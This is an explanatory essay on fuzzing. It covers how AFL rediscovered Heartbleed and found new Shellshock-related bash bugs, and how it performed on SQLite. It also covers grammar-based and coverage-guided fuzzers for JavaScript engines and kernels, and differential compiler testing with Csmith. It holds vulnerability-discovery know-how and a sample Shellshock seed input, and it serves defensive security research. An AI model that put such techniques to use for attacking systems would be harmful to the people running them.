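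AFL could only supply input as files, but TLS messages travel over a network. Boeck therefore wrote a small harness, selftls, that runs an OpenSSL client and server in one program and passes messages between them in memory. It saves each message of the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys, as a file. This produced six files, four of which contained data. The harness can also repeat the handshake with one message replaced by a file the user chooses, which AFL can alter.

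He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's added instructions and AddressSanitizer. The only seed was the first message of the handshake. He used a 512-bit encryption key, far too short to be secure, to make each run faster. He raised AFL's time limit to five seconds per run and switched off its memory limit, since AddressSanitizer reserves terabytes of address space.

After about six hours, AFL recorded its first crash. AddressSanitizer reported an invalid read of 32,768 bytes in the function `tls1_process_heartbeat`, just past the end of a 17,736-byte block.

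The report also shows that the server was still waiting for the client's opening message when it processed the heartbeat. It could do so because the vulnerable versions accepted heartbeats before the handshake was complete. The seed was an ordinary opening message, so AFL had turned it into a heartbeat by itself. Wheeler had expected that a fuzzer that alters existing messages would probably need a heartbeat among its seeds, but AFL did not. The first field of a TLS message gives its type, and changing that field sends the program into different code. AFL keeps changes like this and builds on them.

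The size of the block also matters, because AddressSanitizer treats the whole block as usable. The block held incoming messages and was much larger than most of them, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported an error for the "bird" message with a stated length of 500, even though the reply would contain data that the client never sent. A crash required a stated length above roughly 17,700. About 73 percent of two-byte values are that large, so this was no great obstacle, but the sanitizer was detecting only the larger leaks. SafeGuard compared replies with requests and could in principle have detected smaller ones.

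Two of Boeck's precautions proved unnecessary. He had first compiled OpenSSL without its own memory management because of reports that this feature would defeat memory checkers, but AFL also found the bug with the default settings. He had disabled the random number generator so that each run would behave the same way, but this made no noticeable difference to the time AFL needed.

Kostya Serebryany, one of AddressSanitizer's creators, told Boeck that he had repeated the experiment with the fuzzer in LLVM and that it was even faster. Google's *Finding Heartbleed* has since made the rediscovery a training exercise, using libFuzzer, AddressSanitizer and a ready-made harness for the handshake.

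Boeck was confident that fuzzing could have found Heartbleed, but he did not claim that AFL could easily have found it in early 2014. Few people had heard of AFL then. It needed extra work to support 64-bit programs, and he recalled failing to get an earlier version to run with AddressSanitizer.

### The hindsight objection

AFL's creator was among the first to question the result. Zalewski (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, a mailing-list discussion on the day Boeck published, wrote that people who set out to rediscover a known bug almost inevitably adjust their methods, without realising it, until they find it. He had doubted other toolmakers' claims that their products would have found Heartbleed, and he thought it only fair to treat AFL the same way. He proposed asking whether anyone would have thought to run the tool this way on this code before the bug was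 known and, if so, why nobody did.

Companies had told him they had no time to work on open-source projects. He found this unconvincing, because they would have loved the credit for such a discovery.

Wheeler (2015) accepted the objection as fair but defended the experiment. He pointed out that the reputable makers of static analysis tools had admitted to missing the bug, and that Codenomicon had tested open-source software and received credit for it. He also offered reasons why nobody had done what Boeck did. Older fuzzers rarely got deep into a program and could not detect an invalid read. People take time to learn that tools have improved. AFL could not handle network traffic, so a tester had to write a wrapper first.

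He mainly argued that the value of a rediscovery depends on how general the method is. Coverity's byte-swapping rule applies to few other bugs, whereas anyone can wrap a network protocol so that a file-based fuzzer can test it, as others had done before.

Zalewski agreed that Codenomicon's approach had worked, and thought that protocol-specific fuzzers probably accounted for most of the serious bugs found at the time, but he did not want to excuse his own tool. Wheeler answered that the only way to know how well the method worked was to apply it to more protocols. Arnold (2015), a developer at Canonical, doubted that it would work for many, because saving messages as files suits the handshakes of a few protocols and takes some effort even for those.

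Hindsight seems to have had little influence on Boeck's choice of seeds. A tester who was unconsciously steering towards the bug would probably have included a heartbeat among them, and his harness contains nothing about heartbeats. Concentrating on the first message probably saved time, but if he had divided his effort evenly among all four messages and only the first could lead to the bug, the search would still have taken only about a day instead of six hours. His use of AddressSanitizer owes more to hindsight. Wheeler had recommended it specifically in response to Heartbleed, although Chromium's developers had been combining it with fuzzing since 2011.

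Boeck also ran the same harness on the latest version of OpenSSL, where he knew of no bugs, and found nothing. This is closer to the trial Zalewski wanted, but it is hard to interpret. Many people had searched OpenSSL in the year since Heartbleed, so there may have been little left for a short run to find in that part of the code.

### What was missing before April 2014

Before the disclosure, according to Boeck, hardly anyone had heard of the part of OpenSSL that contained the bug. Schneier believes that thousands of companies relied on the code and none took the time to review it after its release. Kaminsky (2014) thought that it should not have taken heroism and years for someone to notice a problem with a plainly visible length field. Coverity's scans covered the library but missed the flaw. File-based fuzzers could not reach the handshake until somebody wrote a harness.

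Generating an input that triggered Heartbleed would have been the easiest part of finding it. Miller and colleagues note that a single fuzzed packet could expose the bug. A tester who started with a recorded heartbeat would not have needed coverage feedback, because random changes to the length field would soon have produced a large enough number.

Detecting the failure was the larger problem for fuzzing. Both fuzzers that found Heartbleed had an extra check, and neither check was designed specifically for heartbeats. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory use, and SafeGuard's check flagged replies that were too large and had suspicious contents.

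AddressSanitizer was publicly available from 2012, the year OpenSSL 1.0.1 came out, and altering recorded messages was already an old technique. A tester could have combined them with a harness like Boeck's for most of the two years the vulnerable code was in use before disclosure. AFL was probably not ready in time, but finding this bug did not require it. Boeck's experiment is good evidence that the combination works on Heartbleed. It is much weaker evidence of how many unknown bugs the combination would have found in 2013, when a tester would have had to choose among many libraries and protocols without knowing which one contained a bug.

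## What did AFL find in code that experts had already reviewed?

Boeck's experiment could not show that AFL finds unknown bugs, because he knew that Heartbleed was there. A fairer test had come six months earlier, after the disclosure of Shellshock, a vulnerability in bash. Bash is a program that reads and runs commands, and it is included in many Linux systems and Macs. Several security specialists were already searching the relevant part of bash when Zalewski tried AFL on it, and AFL found two vulnerabilities that none of them had reported.

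### Shellshock and its first patch

Programs pass settings to one another in environment variables, named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. Bash also uses them to pass functions, which are named groups of commands, to new copies of itself. If a variable's value began with `() {`, bash treated it as a function definition, whatever the variable was called. It should have only stored the function, but it also ran any commands that followed the definition.

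Web servers often put parts of a visitor's request, such as a cookie, into environment variables before starting other programs. If one of those programs used bash, the visitor could run commands on the server.

The flaw was 25 years old. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, uses bash's change log to date it to 5 August 1989, although many early reports, including Edge (2014), in *Bash gets shellshocked*, gave 1992. Few people knew the feature existed. Wheeler had not heard of it despite using bash daily since about 1995, and neither had Zalewski, who had written a good deal of bash code. There seemed to be no reason for bash to parse ordinary environment variables, as Zalewski (2014) put it in *Healing the bash fork*, so nobody studied or tested the code that did.

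Stéphane Chazelas found the flaw on 12 September 2014 without a fuzzer. He had not read bash's code or seen an attack either, he told a security mailing list (Chazelas, 2014). In July he had found a vulnerability in the GNU C library that also involved environment variables, which made him wonder what else could go wrong when a server uses bash to handle remote logins. He writes in *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found* that the login service accepted certain variables from the person connecting, and that he vaguely remembered bash storing functions in variables.

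Chet Ramey, the maintainer of bash, wrote a patch that made bash stop at the end of the function definition. It came out with the public announcement on 24 September. But bash was still passing text from strangers to its parser, which nobody had designed to withstand hostile input. Florian Weimer of Red Hat, a Linux company, raised this concern within three hours. Later that day, Tavis Ormandy of Google reported an input that got past the patch.

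Researchers had found two more problems by the next day. Weimer and Todd Sabin separately found that a command with too many blocks of quoted text overflowed a fixed-size array. Weimer also found an error in the handling of deeply nested loops. *Non-upstream patches for bash* (Sidhpurwala, 2014) forwards a message in which Weimer credits "internal analysis" without describing it. The loop error was visible only with AddressSanitizer, so he was probably running tests as well as reading the code.

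Weimer also wrote a broader fix. It makes bash look for functions only in variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix, and a visitor to a website can't choose those names. Ramey adopted a version of the fix on 27 September.

### One seed

Zalewski gave AFL one seed, a short and valid function definition, as described by Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*:

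```
() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }
```

The definition contains a nested function and a command that creates an empty file called bar. A small harness put each altered copy of the definition into an environment variable and started bash.

AFL had no description of the shell's language, but it derived about 1,000 distinct test cases from this seed. The test cases it kept preserved the opening `() {`. If a change damaged those characters, bash never sent the text to its function parser, so the copy reached little new code and AFL discarded it.

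AFL hit three of the four problems that people had already reported, then two new ones. The full list is:

| CVE number | Found by | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-6271 (the original) | Chazelas | Bash runs commands placed after a function definition | Commands run |
| CVE-2014-7169 | Ormandy | The parser looks for a file name beyond the end of the variable | A file appears |
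| CVE-2014-7186 | Weimer, Sabin | Too many quoted blocks overflow an array | Crash |
| CVE-2014-7187 | Weimer | Very deeply nested loops cause an access just outside an array | Memory checker only |
| CVE-2014-6277 | AFL | Bash treats memory that it never filled in as an address | Crash |
| CVE-2014-6278 | AFL | Nested commands confuse the parser, which runs whatever follows | Commands run |

AFL rediscovered three of the bugs, including Ormandy's file-name problem and the array overflow. The third was probably the original flaw, since revealing the loop error requires more than a hundred levels of nesting and a memory checker.

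Zalewski gave two different accounts of the running time. In his mailing-list announcement, he said AFL ran for "a couple of hours on a single core". On his blog, he wrote that it found only known problems in the first few hours, CVE-2014-6277 soon afterwards and CVE-2014-6278 a few hours after that. Even by the longer account, AFL ran for less than a day on one processor core.

The second new bug was more serious because, like the original flaw, it let an attacker run any command. Zalewski said he was not entirely sure why the parser behaved this way. His test worked on bash 4.2 and 4.3 but not on older versions, and he suspected a change made a few years earlier, so this bug was probably much younger than Shellshock.

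Ramey (2014), in *Testing for Shellshock ... combinatorics and latest(Shellshock) Bash Vulnerability*, wrote that the fuzzer had found bugs that had gone unreported in bash for years, and called this "a testament to the value of the approach". He asked Zalewski to keep fuzzing the patched version but received no reply.

### How AFL kept an input that did not crash

The input that triggered CVE-2014-6277 crashed bash, so AFL saved it as a failure. The input for CVE-2014-6278 made bash run a command and carry on, which AFL does not check for. AFL most likely kept that input in its corpus because it made bash run new code, as the other thousand inputs there had, and nothing would have marked it as dangerous.

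The sign that something was wrong came from outside AFL. Zalewski listed a crash, the creation of a file, and the start of another program as signs of failure for the bash run. Bash normally stores a function without running it, so if the seed's command created a file, bash had run text that it should only have stored.

In *shellshock fuzz*, a later set of instructions for repeating the experiment, the user starts bash in an empty directory, with a command that does nothing, and watches for new files. If one appears, the user finds the input responsible by comparing the file's creation time with those of new entries in the corpus. The code in these instructions dates from April 2015, so they do not document the original run, and Zalewski does not say in either of his accounts which sign exposed CVE-2014-6278. It was most likely a stray file, because AFL had already hit Ormandy's bug, which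 produces one.

This arrangement worked because the test gave bash nothing to do, so any visible action was suspicious. Most shell failures are harder to recognise. Crispin Cowan, a security specialist, told Wheeler that it is much harder to detect that a program has run an attacker's text as commands than to detect memory corruption. Ramey worried that it would also be laborious to pick out error messages that are themselves bugs, because bash rejects most random input with a syntax error and is usually right to do so.

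### SQLite and the limits of ordinary use

Bash was old, but its parser had received little security testing before September 2014. The fuzzer has also found bugs in software with a much stronger testing record. Zalewski's list of AFL's finds includes libraries that read images (libpng, libtiff and two JPEG libraries), fonts (FreeType) and archives (libarchive), as well as the encryption software OpenSSL, GnuTLS and GnuPG. Other users found many of these bugs. The list is good evidence that AFL works on many kinds of parser, but it leaves out runs that found nothing, so it gives no success rate.

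SQLite, a small database built into programs such as web browsers, is a strong case because its developers test it heavily. Zalewski's post *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015) describes SQLite as "exceptionally well-tested and robust". SQLite's documentation now credits AFL with making fuzzing effective at finding bugs, and says AFL can discover behaviours "that were never envisioned by the designers".

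AFL also benefited from checks the developers had written themselves. SQLite's code contains more than 6,000 assertions, which are statements by a programmer of what must be true at a given point, and a special build stops if one is false. According to *Bug*, a post on the SQLite forum, Zalewski found bugs much faster once he switched these checks on. The programmers had written down the correct conditions but had not thought of the inputs that would break them. Loden (2015) noted in *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)* that the developers were also adapting the code to help AFL within days of Zalewski's report.

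Gutmann (2016), in *Fuzzing Code with AFL*, explains that such bugs survive in software that seems to work because most people use a program in a few standard ways and never trigger them. He cites a study in which a third of the software faults would each cause a failure, on average, less than once in 5,000 years of running. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a program handles unusual input correctly.

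Gutmann wrote the encryption toolkit cryptlib and fuzzed it himself. He started AFL with a key file in PKCS #15 format and was surprised to find himself stepping through the code for PGP keyrings, which use a completely different format. AFL had turned the key file into a syntactically valid but meaningless PGP keyring. He reports no bug from this, but it shows that AFL can cross between parts of a program that even the program's author thinks of as separate.

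### Independent rediscovery

By the spring of 2015, OpenSSL had received unusual attention for a year. Boeck's Heartbleed harness, which tested only the opening handshake, had found nothing in the latest version. He also began fuzzing every kind of file that OpenSSL reads, which uncovered the vulnerability CVE-2015-1789.

The flaw is in a function that compares the dates on certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. It didn't properly check the date's length, so a malformed certificate could make it read a few bytes too far and possibly crash the program. OpenSSL (2015) rated the flaw as moderate severity and listed all four release lines it then supported as affected. Two of these were older than the line that introduced Heartbleed, so the flaw probably dates from before 2012. It was also in the version in which Boeck's handshake test found nothing.

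Robert Swiecki of Google reported the same flaw three days before Boeck did. OpenSSL dates the reports to 8 and 11 April. The Fuzzing Project's *Courier mail server*, a page of posts from Boeck's blog, also puts them three days apart, but in March, so one source presumably has the wrong month. Boeck doesn't name the fuzzer he used for this bug, though AFL was his usual tool, and OpenSSL doesn't say how Swiecki found it.

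The same advisory contains other signs that many people were searching OpenSSL for bugs. By OpenSSL's dates, five people reported four of the flaws it fixed between 31 March and 18 April, including one reported by Zalewski. It also covers an older bug that one person reported in March 2014 and two Google employees later reported again. In bash, Weimer and Sabin had each found the array overflow independently before AFL did. Heartbleed also had two discoverers within two weeks.

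One explanation is that a fuzzer can easily reach an input no person would think of. Two people with similar tools and seeds may then find the same bug, and so may an attacker. Zalewski gave this as one reason for publishing the details of the bash bugs, since anyone could reproduce them with a free tool. Some of the overlap could also come from Heartbleed, which had led many people to examine the same library, so two of them might have found the same bug at about the same time even if it was hard to find.

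Boeck thought it was good news that fuzzing had trouble finding anything new in OpenSSL. But people could find a bug without understanding it. He had also reported errors in OpenSSL's code for reading ASN.1 definition files, which describe data structures. Neither he nor the developers thought these errors were security problems. About a year later he added that one of them was more severe than anyone had thought. It is probably the bug described by OpenSSL (2016), whose security impact "was not known at the time" of the fix in April 2015.

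### Unforeseen inputs in familiar code

Before 12 September 2014, nobody was looking at the code behind Shellshock. Zalewski thought a fuzzer would have had a good chance of finding the flaw, but someone would first have had to set it up to test environment variables, and few people knew that bash parsed them. He also thought that someone with a security background could have spotted the problem just by reading about the feature in a book on bash. Chazelas found it in much the same way, by combining two facts about different programs.

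The public reports available after 24 September identified the parser, the kind of variable that reached it and the characters that a definition had to start with. Zalewski built all of this into his harness and seed. AFL then generated the inputs, two of which exposed bugs that several capable people had missed.

The experts had been searching for only about a week, and some of them were writing patches at the same time. Weimer's fix also made further parser bugs less urgent, so they had less reason to search by hand. The episode is good evidence that fuzzing can find bugs that a short, intense expert search misses, but it does not show that AFL would beat a careful audit. SQLite is better evidence on that point, because its developers had tested it for years.

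The specialists could protect people from the particular inputs without foreseeing them. Weimer had warned on the first day that bugs in the exposed parser could cause another critical problem. The fix he posted on 25 September blocked both of AFL's discoveries, six days before Zalewski published their details.

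## How much does it help to tell the fuzzer what valid input looks like?

The two new bugs AFL found in bash were in the parser, the first code to receive untrusted input. In a browser's JavaScript engine, much of the code that interests attackers runs only on input the parser accepts, and the parser rejects most of what AFL generates. A fuzzer given a description of the language can generate input the parser accepts, and in experiments on interpreters this has greatly increased the amount of code reached. However, the fuzzer then tests mainly what whoever wrote the description thought of.

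AFL is a mutation-based fuzzer, which makes new inputs by altering existing ones. A grammar-based fuzzer makes inputs from a written description of the valid format.

### One sum, two fuzzers

A grammar is a set of replacement rules. Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues (2019), in *NAUTILUS*, explain the idea with a small example, which shortens to three rules for JavaScript sums:

```
STMT   → a = EXPR
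EXPR   → NUMBER  or  EXPR + EXPR
NUMBER → 1  or  2
```

The fuzzer starts from STMT and keeps replacing the words in capitals, picking at random wherever a rule offers a choice, until none remain. It might go from `a = EXPR` to `a = EXPR + EXPR` and end with `a = 1 + 2`. A mutation-based fuzzer instead needs somebody to supply an input such as `a = 1 + 2`, and then alters its bytes.

| Input | How a fuzzer could make it | What the engine does |
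|---|---|---|
| `a = 1xf` | Change a few bytes of `a = 1 + 2` | Rejects it in the parser |
| `a = 1 - 2` | Flip two neighbouring bits of the plus sign | Runs it, including the code for subtraction |
| `a = 1 + 1 + 1 + 2` | Follow the grammar | Runs it |
| `a = 1 + b` | Follow a larger grammar with variable names | Parses it, then stops because `b` does not exist |

A JavaScript engine's parser turns a program's text into a tree, a compiler turns the tree into simple instructions called bytecode, and an interpreter runs them. If a piece of code runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into fast machine code. The parser rejects `a = 1xf`, so the later stages never run. AFL may even keep this input and spend time on variations of it, because a new kind of syntax error exercises new code in the parser.

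Mutation reached subtraction because one small change turned a valid program into another valid one. Most valid programs that use different features are many changes apart, and the programs in between are invalid. Checksums, which are numbers stored in a file so that software can detect damage, cause a similar problem because any change to the data makes the checksum wrong. If the program compares the whole checksum in one step, AFL faces the same obstacle as with a magic value.

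The grammar has the opposite weakness. Its rules contain no minus sign, so a fuzzer that follows them would never test subtraction. Simple grammars also can't make two distant parts of an input agree, so an XML grammar can produce `<a>foo</b>`, whose tags don't match. Nautilus, a fuzzer built by Aschermann and colleagues, lets users handle such cases by attaching short scripts to the rules. Even a program with correct syntax may not run. As The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Input Fragments* points out, a language's grammar usually leaves out requirements such as declaring a variable before using it.

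### Deliberate mistakes

A fuzzer can also use a description of valid input to generate invalid input. PROTOS, a project of the University of Oulu and the Finnish research centre VTT, modelled network protocols and then inserted anomalies into otherwise correct messages. Its best-known test suite, from early 2002, covered SNMP, a protocol for monitoring routers and other network equipment. The suite contained about 53,000 packets, according to a 2002 post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators.

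The group chose SNMP after finding flaws in software for LDAP, another protocol that encodes its messages in the same complicated way. In the newsletter The Simple Times (2002), the group described failures in two layers of the software. Length fields that indicated 2 GB of data caused failures in the decoders, the code that unpacks a message. Other packets were correctly encoded but contained odd values, such as a very long community name, which works rather like a password. These passed through the decoder and overflowed buffers in the code that ran after it.

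Random byte changes could plausibly have produced the false lengths. They would have been much less likely to produce the long names, because SNMP messages nest blocks inside one another and the length of every enclosing block has to match its contents.

The researchers tested about ten products themselves, and vendors received more than 130 reports in all. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, confirmed that the suite had revealed flaws in a wide range of products. PROTOS was not compared with another method, and the reports do not each represent a distinct bug. But the result shows that many vendors had never tried such packets, even though SNMP was more than ten years old by then. Defensics, the fuzzer that found Heartbleed, generates messages the same way PROTOS does.

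### Old test cases as raw material

JavaScript engine developers accumulate thousands of small test programs, many of which once triggered a bug. Holler and Herzig's *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* describes LangFuzz, a fuzzer that uses these programs to get around the problem of undeclared variables. LangFuzz uses a grammar to cut the programs into fragments, such as an expression or a loop. It then takes one program, replaces a few of its fragments with others of the same type, and renames the variables in each new fragment to match ones the program already uses. About half of the replacements come from the test programs, and LangFuzz generates the rest from the grammar.

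The baseline was jsfunfuzz, Jesse Ruderman's JavaScript fuzzer, which had already found more than 1,000 defects in Mozilla's engine. *CodeAlchemist* (2019) explains that jsfunfuzz generates programs from a grammar its author wrote by hand for fuzzing. Mozilla ran it daily and fixed what it found, so a test on the newest version would have favoured LangFuzz. Holler and Herzig instead picked five development periods in the summer of 2010, ran both fuzzers for 24 hours on each, and counted only bugs introduced during that period.

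jsfunfuzz found 15 such bugs and LangFuzz found 8, with only 3 in common. A general tool with a grammar and a test suite was therefore about half as productive as one that an expert had tuned to JavaScript for years, but most of its finds were different.

Holler and Herzig also ran LangFuzz with only generated fragments and with only reused ones, for 72 hours on two of the five stretches. On one stretch, generation found 25 bugs and reuse found 20, with 14 in common. On the other, generation found 17 and reuse found 22, with 15 in common. These were single runs of a random process, so it means little which method found more, but each found bugs that the other missed.

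Starting the engine is slow, so LangFuzz ran many tests in one session to save time. This unintentionally helped it find bugs, because most of the defects in the experiments appeared only after several tests in a row, when earlier programs had left the engine in an unusual state. In four months of trials on current engines from Mozilla and Google, LangFuzz found 164 defects, and the developers classed 31 of them as security-related. The Fuzzing Book puts its later total at more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters.

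### Adding coverage to a grammar

Nautilus combines a grammar, which AFL lacked, with coverage feedback, which LangFuzz lacked. It generates programs from the grammar, keeps those that reach new code, and swaps parts between them, such as one expression for another. It doesn't need seed inputs.

Aschermann and colleagues tested Nautilus on interpreters for four languages: ChakraCore (the JavaScript engine then in Microsoft's Edge browser), mruby (Ruby), PHP and Lua. They gave AFL a strong start, with 1,000 programs generated from Nautilus's grammar and a dictionary of the grammar's words. They also ran Nautilus with its coverage feedback switched off. They ran each configuration 20 times for 24 hours, and the table gives the average share of the interpreter's branches that each one reached.

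| Target | Seeds alone | AFL | Grammar without feedback | Grammar with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChakraCore | 14.7% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| mruby | 25.7% | 28.0% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| PHP | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Lua | 39.4% | 54.4% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

In 24 hours, AFL added almost nothing to its seeds on PHP. On Lua it did better than the grammar fuzzer without feedback, although the paper says the grammar won on every program. On all four programs, using the grammar with feedback gained more over the seeds than the combined gains of AFL and the grammar fuzzer without feedback. AFL's score also depended partly on the grammar, which had generated its seeds.

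Nautilus found 13 new bugs, seven of them in mruby, and the other fuzzers found none during the evaluation. Two of the mruby bugs came from a line of Ruby that calls a method on every object in existence. Nobody had designed the line. Nautilus assembled it from parts in the grammar, and the feedback preserved it. Normally a fuzzer has to guess a method name and also pick an object that has that method. With this line, any correct name immediately reached new code, and Nautilus could then work out the arguments step by step.

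### Reaching the JIT compiler and the kernel

A test program can run without errors and still never reach the code a tester cares about. A JIT compiler runs only after the same code has run many times in a predictable way. It then makes assumptions, for example that an array will always hold decimal numbers, and removes checks that seem unnecessary. If a later step breaks an assumption and the compiler hasn't allowed for that, the engine may treat a number that an attacker chose as a memory address.

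Earlier JavaScript fuzzers often wrapped every statement in code that catches errors, so that one mistake would not end the program. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *FUZZILLI*, found that this hides bugs in the JIT compiler, because the compiler optimises wrapped code differently. When they added the wrapping to programs that had triggered such bugs, most stopped triggering them.

The fuzzer Fuzzilli mutates programs written in its own simple language, in which each instruction does one thing, such as adding two variables. It can change which variable an instruction uses, change the operation, or copy in a chain of dependent instructions from another program. It then translates the result into JavaScript, runs it, and keeps it if it finishes without an error and reaches new code. Fuzzilli can start from a single line. Between 50 and 75 percent of its programs run correctly.

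Fuzzilli found 17 security vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox over six months, running in week-long sessions on around 500 processor cores. Three of them had been in the code for more than three years. For comparison, Groß and colleagues ran Superion, a version of AFL that mutates JavaScript's syntax trees. They report that Fuzzilli did better overall, and that Superion gained little coverage even with a comprehensive set of seeds.

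Fuzzilli also has some deliberate gaps in coverage. Its developers did not consider the parser interesting, so it never sends the parser malformed text. Its language covers only a subset of JavaScript, so it can't find a bug that depends on a missing feature until someone adds that feature.

Google's syzkaller applies a similar idea to operating-system kernels, chiefly Linux. Programs ask a kernel for services through system calls, and many calls work only after others have run. A program can't read from a file, for instance, until another call has opened it and returned a number that identifies it. People write descriptions of the calls, including the type of value each one takes and returns, and syzkaller uses these descriptions, along with coverage feedback, to build sequences of calls. Calls made with random values would mostly return error codes. A device driver whose calls nobody has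 described is likely to get much less testing.

### Partial descriptions

Writing a full grammar takes work, so many fuzzers use simpler aids. The simplest is a dictionary, a list of strings such as `function` or `<![CDATA[` that the fuzzer inserts whole. The fuzzer no longer has to guess a long sequence byte by byte, but it still has to find out where each string belongs. AFL's dictionary did not help it get any further into PHP.

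Structure-aware mutation starts from existing inputs but changes them in meaningful units. *Superion* (2018) describes a fuzzer that parses each input into a tree and replaces one branch with another, from the same input or a different one. *Token-Level Fuzzing* (2023) works at a level between bytes and trees, changing whole words and symbols without requiring the result to be valid JavaScript. It reports more bugs and better coverage than Superion, so following the grammar strictly is not always an advantage.

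A recent experiment on PCRE, a library for regular expressions (patterns for searching text), suggests that a grammar alone may add little. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) compares three fuzzers:

| Fuzzer | Patterns tried | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | About 156 million | 11.81% |
| Grammar-based | About 5.3 million | 12.66% |
| ReTest: tree mutation with coverage feedback and real patterns as seeds | About 40,000 | 40.12% |

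ReTest reached more than three times as much code with a tiny fraction of the attempts. It also uncovered three bugs, though during development rather than in this comparison, and the other fuzzers found none. Its 1,000 seeds came from a collection of 500,000 patterns. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the seeds from that of the mutation method, but the people who wrote those patterns had already combined features that random generation would rarely put together.

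Some fuzzers try to learn the structure by themselves. GRIMOIRE uses coverage to work out which parts of an input matter, then recombines them, without a grammar from the user. *GRIMOIRE* (Blazytko, Aschermann and colleagues, 2019) reports 19 memory-corruption bugs in real programs. AFL had done something similar when it built a JPEG from the word "hello", although a JPEG header is much simpler than a programming language.

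Language models are another way to give a fuzzer this knowledge without writing rules. Montage, an early example, used a neural network trained on pieces of JavaScript syntax trees to write new test programs. Groß and colleagues report that it found 37 bugs, three of which received CVE numbers. The network still needed programs written by people to learn from. More recent models can also write harnesses, and Google uses them to do this for OSS-Fuzz, its service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. A model that writes a harness also chooses which code to test, which people used to do.

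### Where the knowledge came from

*Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing* (2021) points out that both grammars and good seeds need experts, and that their work gets harder as JavaScript grows. In the successful cases, the experts supplied the format and also used what they knew about earlier bugs.

Aschermann and colleagues read past security reports for mruby before fuzzing it. Almost none of the bugs had depended on unusual strings or numbers, so they cut most of these out of the grammar, along with alternative ways of calling a method. The fuzzer then found several vulnerabilities. These cuts were a sensible use of limited computer time, but they left the fuzzer little chance of finding a bug that did need an unusual string. If the next tester reads the resulting reports, strings will again seem not to matter.

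Other fuzzers also use knowledge of past bugs. Fuzzilli includes hand-written generators for JavaScript features that have caused trouble before. *FuzzJIT* (2023) describes mutations that emphasise the program elements most likely to expose JIT bugs, and reports 33 new bugs in four engines in one month. *PatchFuzz* (2025) treats programs that triggered past vulnerabilities as more valuable seeds than ordinary tests. It notes that one public collection of such programs has not been updated since 2019 because maintaining it takes so much manual effort.

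These methods still find unknown bugs, sometimes close to ones that people thought they had fixed. Google's developers fixed a bug that LangFuzz had found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and added the program that triggered it to their tests. Starting from that test, LangFuzz made random changes and soon caused the same failure again, because the fix was incomplete.

Search can't easily make up for a gap in what the fuzzer has been told about valid input. LangFuzz once made Mozilla's engine fail with a short loop that turned negative zero into text. jsfunfuzz had been running on the same engine every day without triggering the failure. After reading the report, Ruderman adjusted jsfunfuzz, and it produced an even shorter program that caused the same failure.

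## How can a fuzzer notice a wrong answer that causes no crash?

A fuzzer can notice a wrong answer if it has something to compare the answer with. It can give the same input to another program that should produce the same result, or it can give the same program a second input whose result should relate to the first result in a known way. Neither method requires working out the correct answer in advance.

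Compilers badly need such checks. A programmer will notice at once if a compiler crashes, but if it miscompiles a program, turning correct source code into instructions that do something else, the programmer will probably look for the mistake in their own code.

### The same input to several programs

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree and treats disagreement as a bug. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator wrote random C programs, and scripts compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, or if the compiler under test crashed or never finished, the scripts saved the program for a person to examine. Few programs caused a difference, so people had to examine only a tiny share of the tests.

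Some of the code that exposed errors was very short:

| C code | What a compiler did |
|---|---|
| `if (1.1)` | Treated the condition as false, though any non-zero number counts as true |
| `x != 0 ? x/x : 1` | Produced a wrong answer |
| `(++n,0) ? -- n: 1` | Ignored the instruction to add one to `n` |
| `1 == 1 == 1` | Rejected it, though it is valid C |

McKeeman sorted test programs into seven levels, from random characters up to programs modelled on real code. Comparisons first became interesting at the fourth level, where programs declare every variable and combine types correctly, because some of them ran and produced output.

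Compilers can produce different results without a bug, because the C standard allows more than one way to handle some code. When McKeeman's scripts found a difference, they generated the program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. A difference also doesn't show which compiler is wrong. McKeeman suggested treating the majority result as correct, leaving the makers of the other compilers to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong. If every compiler has the same bug, comparing their results won't reveal it.

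Developers often disliked the results, and a typical reply to a bug report was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman conceded that a team with a long list of known bugs gains little from a tool that finds more. He also suggested comparing a new version of a compiler with the old one, and testers can compare two versions of an AI model in much the same way.

### Csmith

The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for the variable. If a program does any of these, a compiler may produce any result, so a disagreement between compilers doesn't show that either has a bug. The standard also leaves 52 choices open, such as the order in which a program works out a function's arguments. McKeeman's scripts checked for some of these problems after finding a difference. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues,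 2011) describes Csmith, a generator that avoids them while it writes the program.

Csmith gives every variable a starting value and forces array positions into range. It replaces arithmetic that might overflow with calls to functions that check the numbers first. It also tracks where each pointer might point, and discards any new code that could use an invalid pointer. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables. If the checksum changes when the tester switches compilers or optimisation settings, one of the compilers has a bug. About 10 percent of the programs apparently never finish, so the tester sets a time limit.

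Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Most were in the two main open-source compilers, GCC (79) and LLVM (202). The GCC developers classed 25 of theirs as serious enough to block a release. Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, and the rest made it crash or fail in some other visible way. An oracle that detected only crashes would therefore have missed about a third of them. Turning off optimisation is a common precaution, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with it off.

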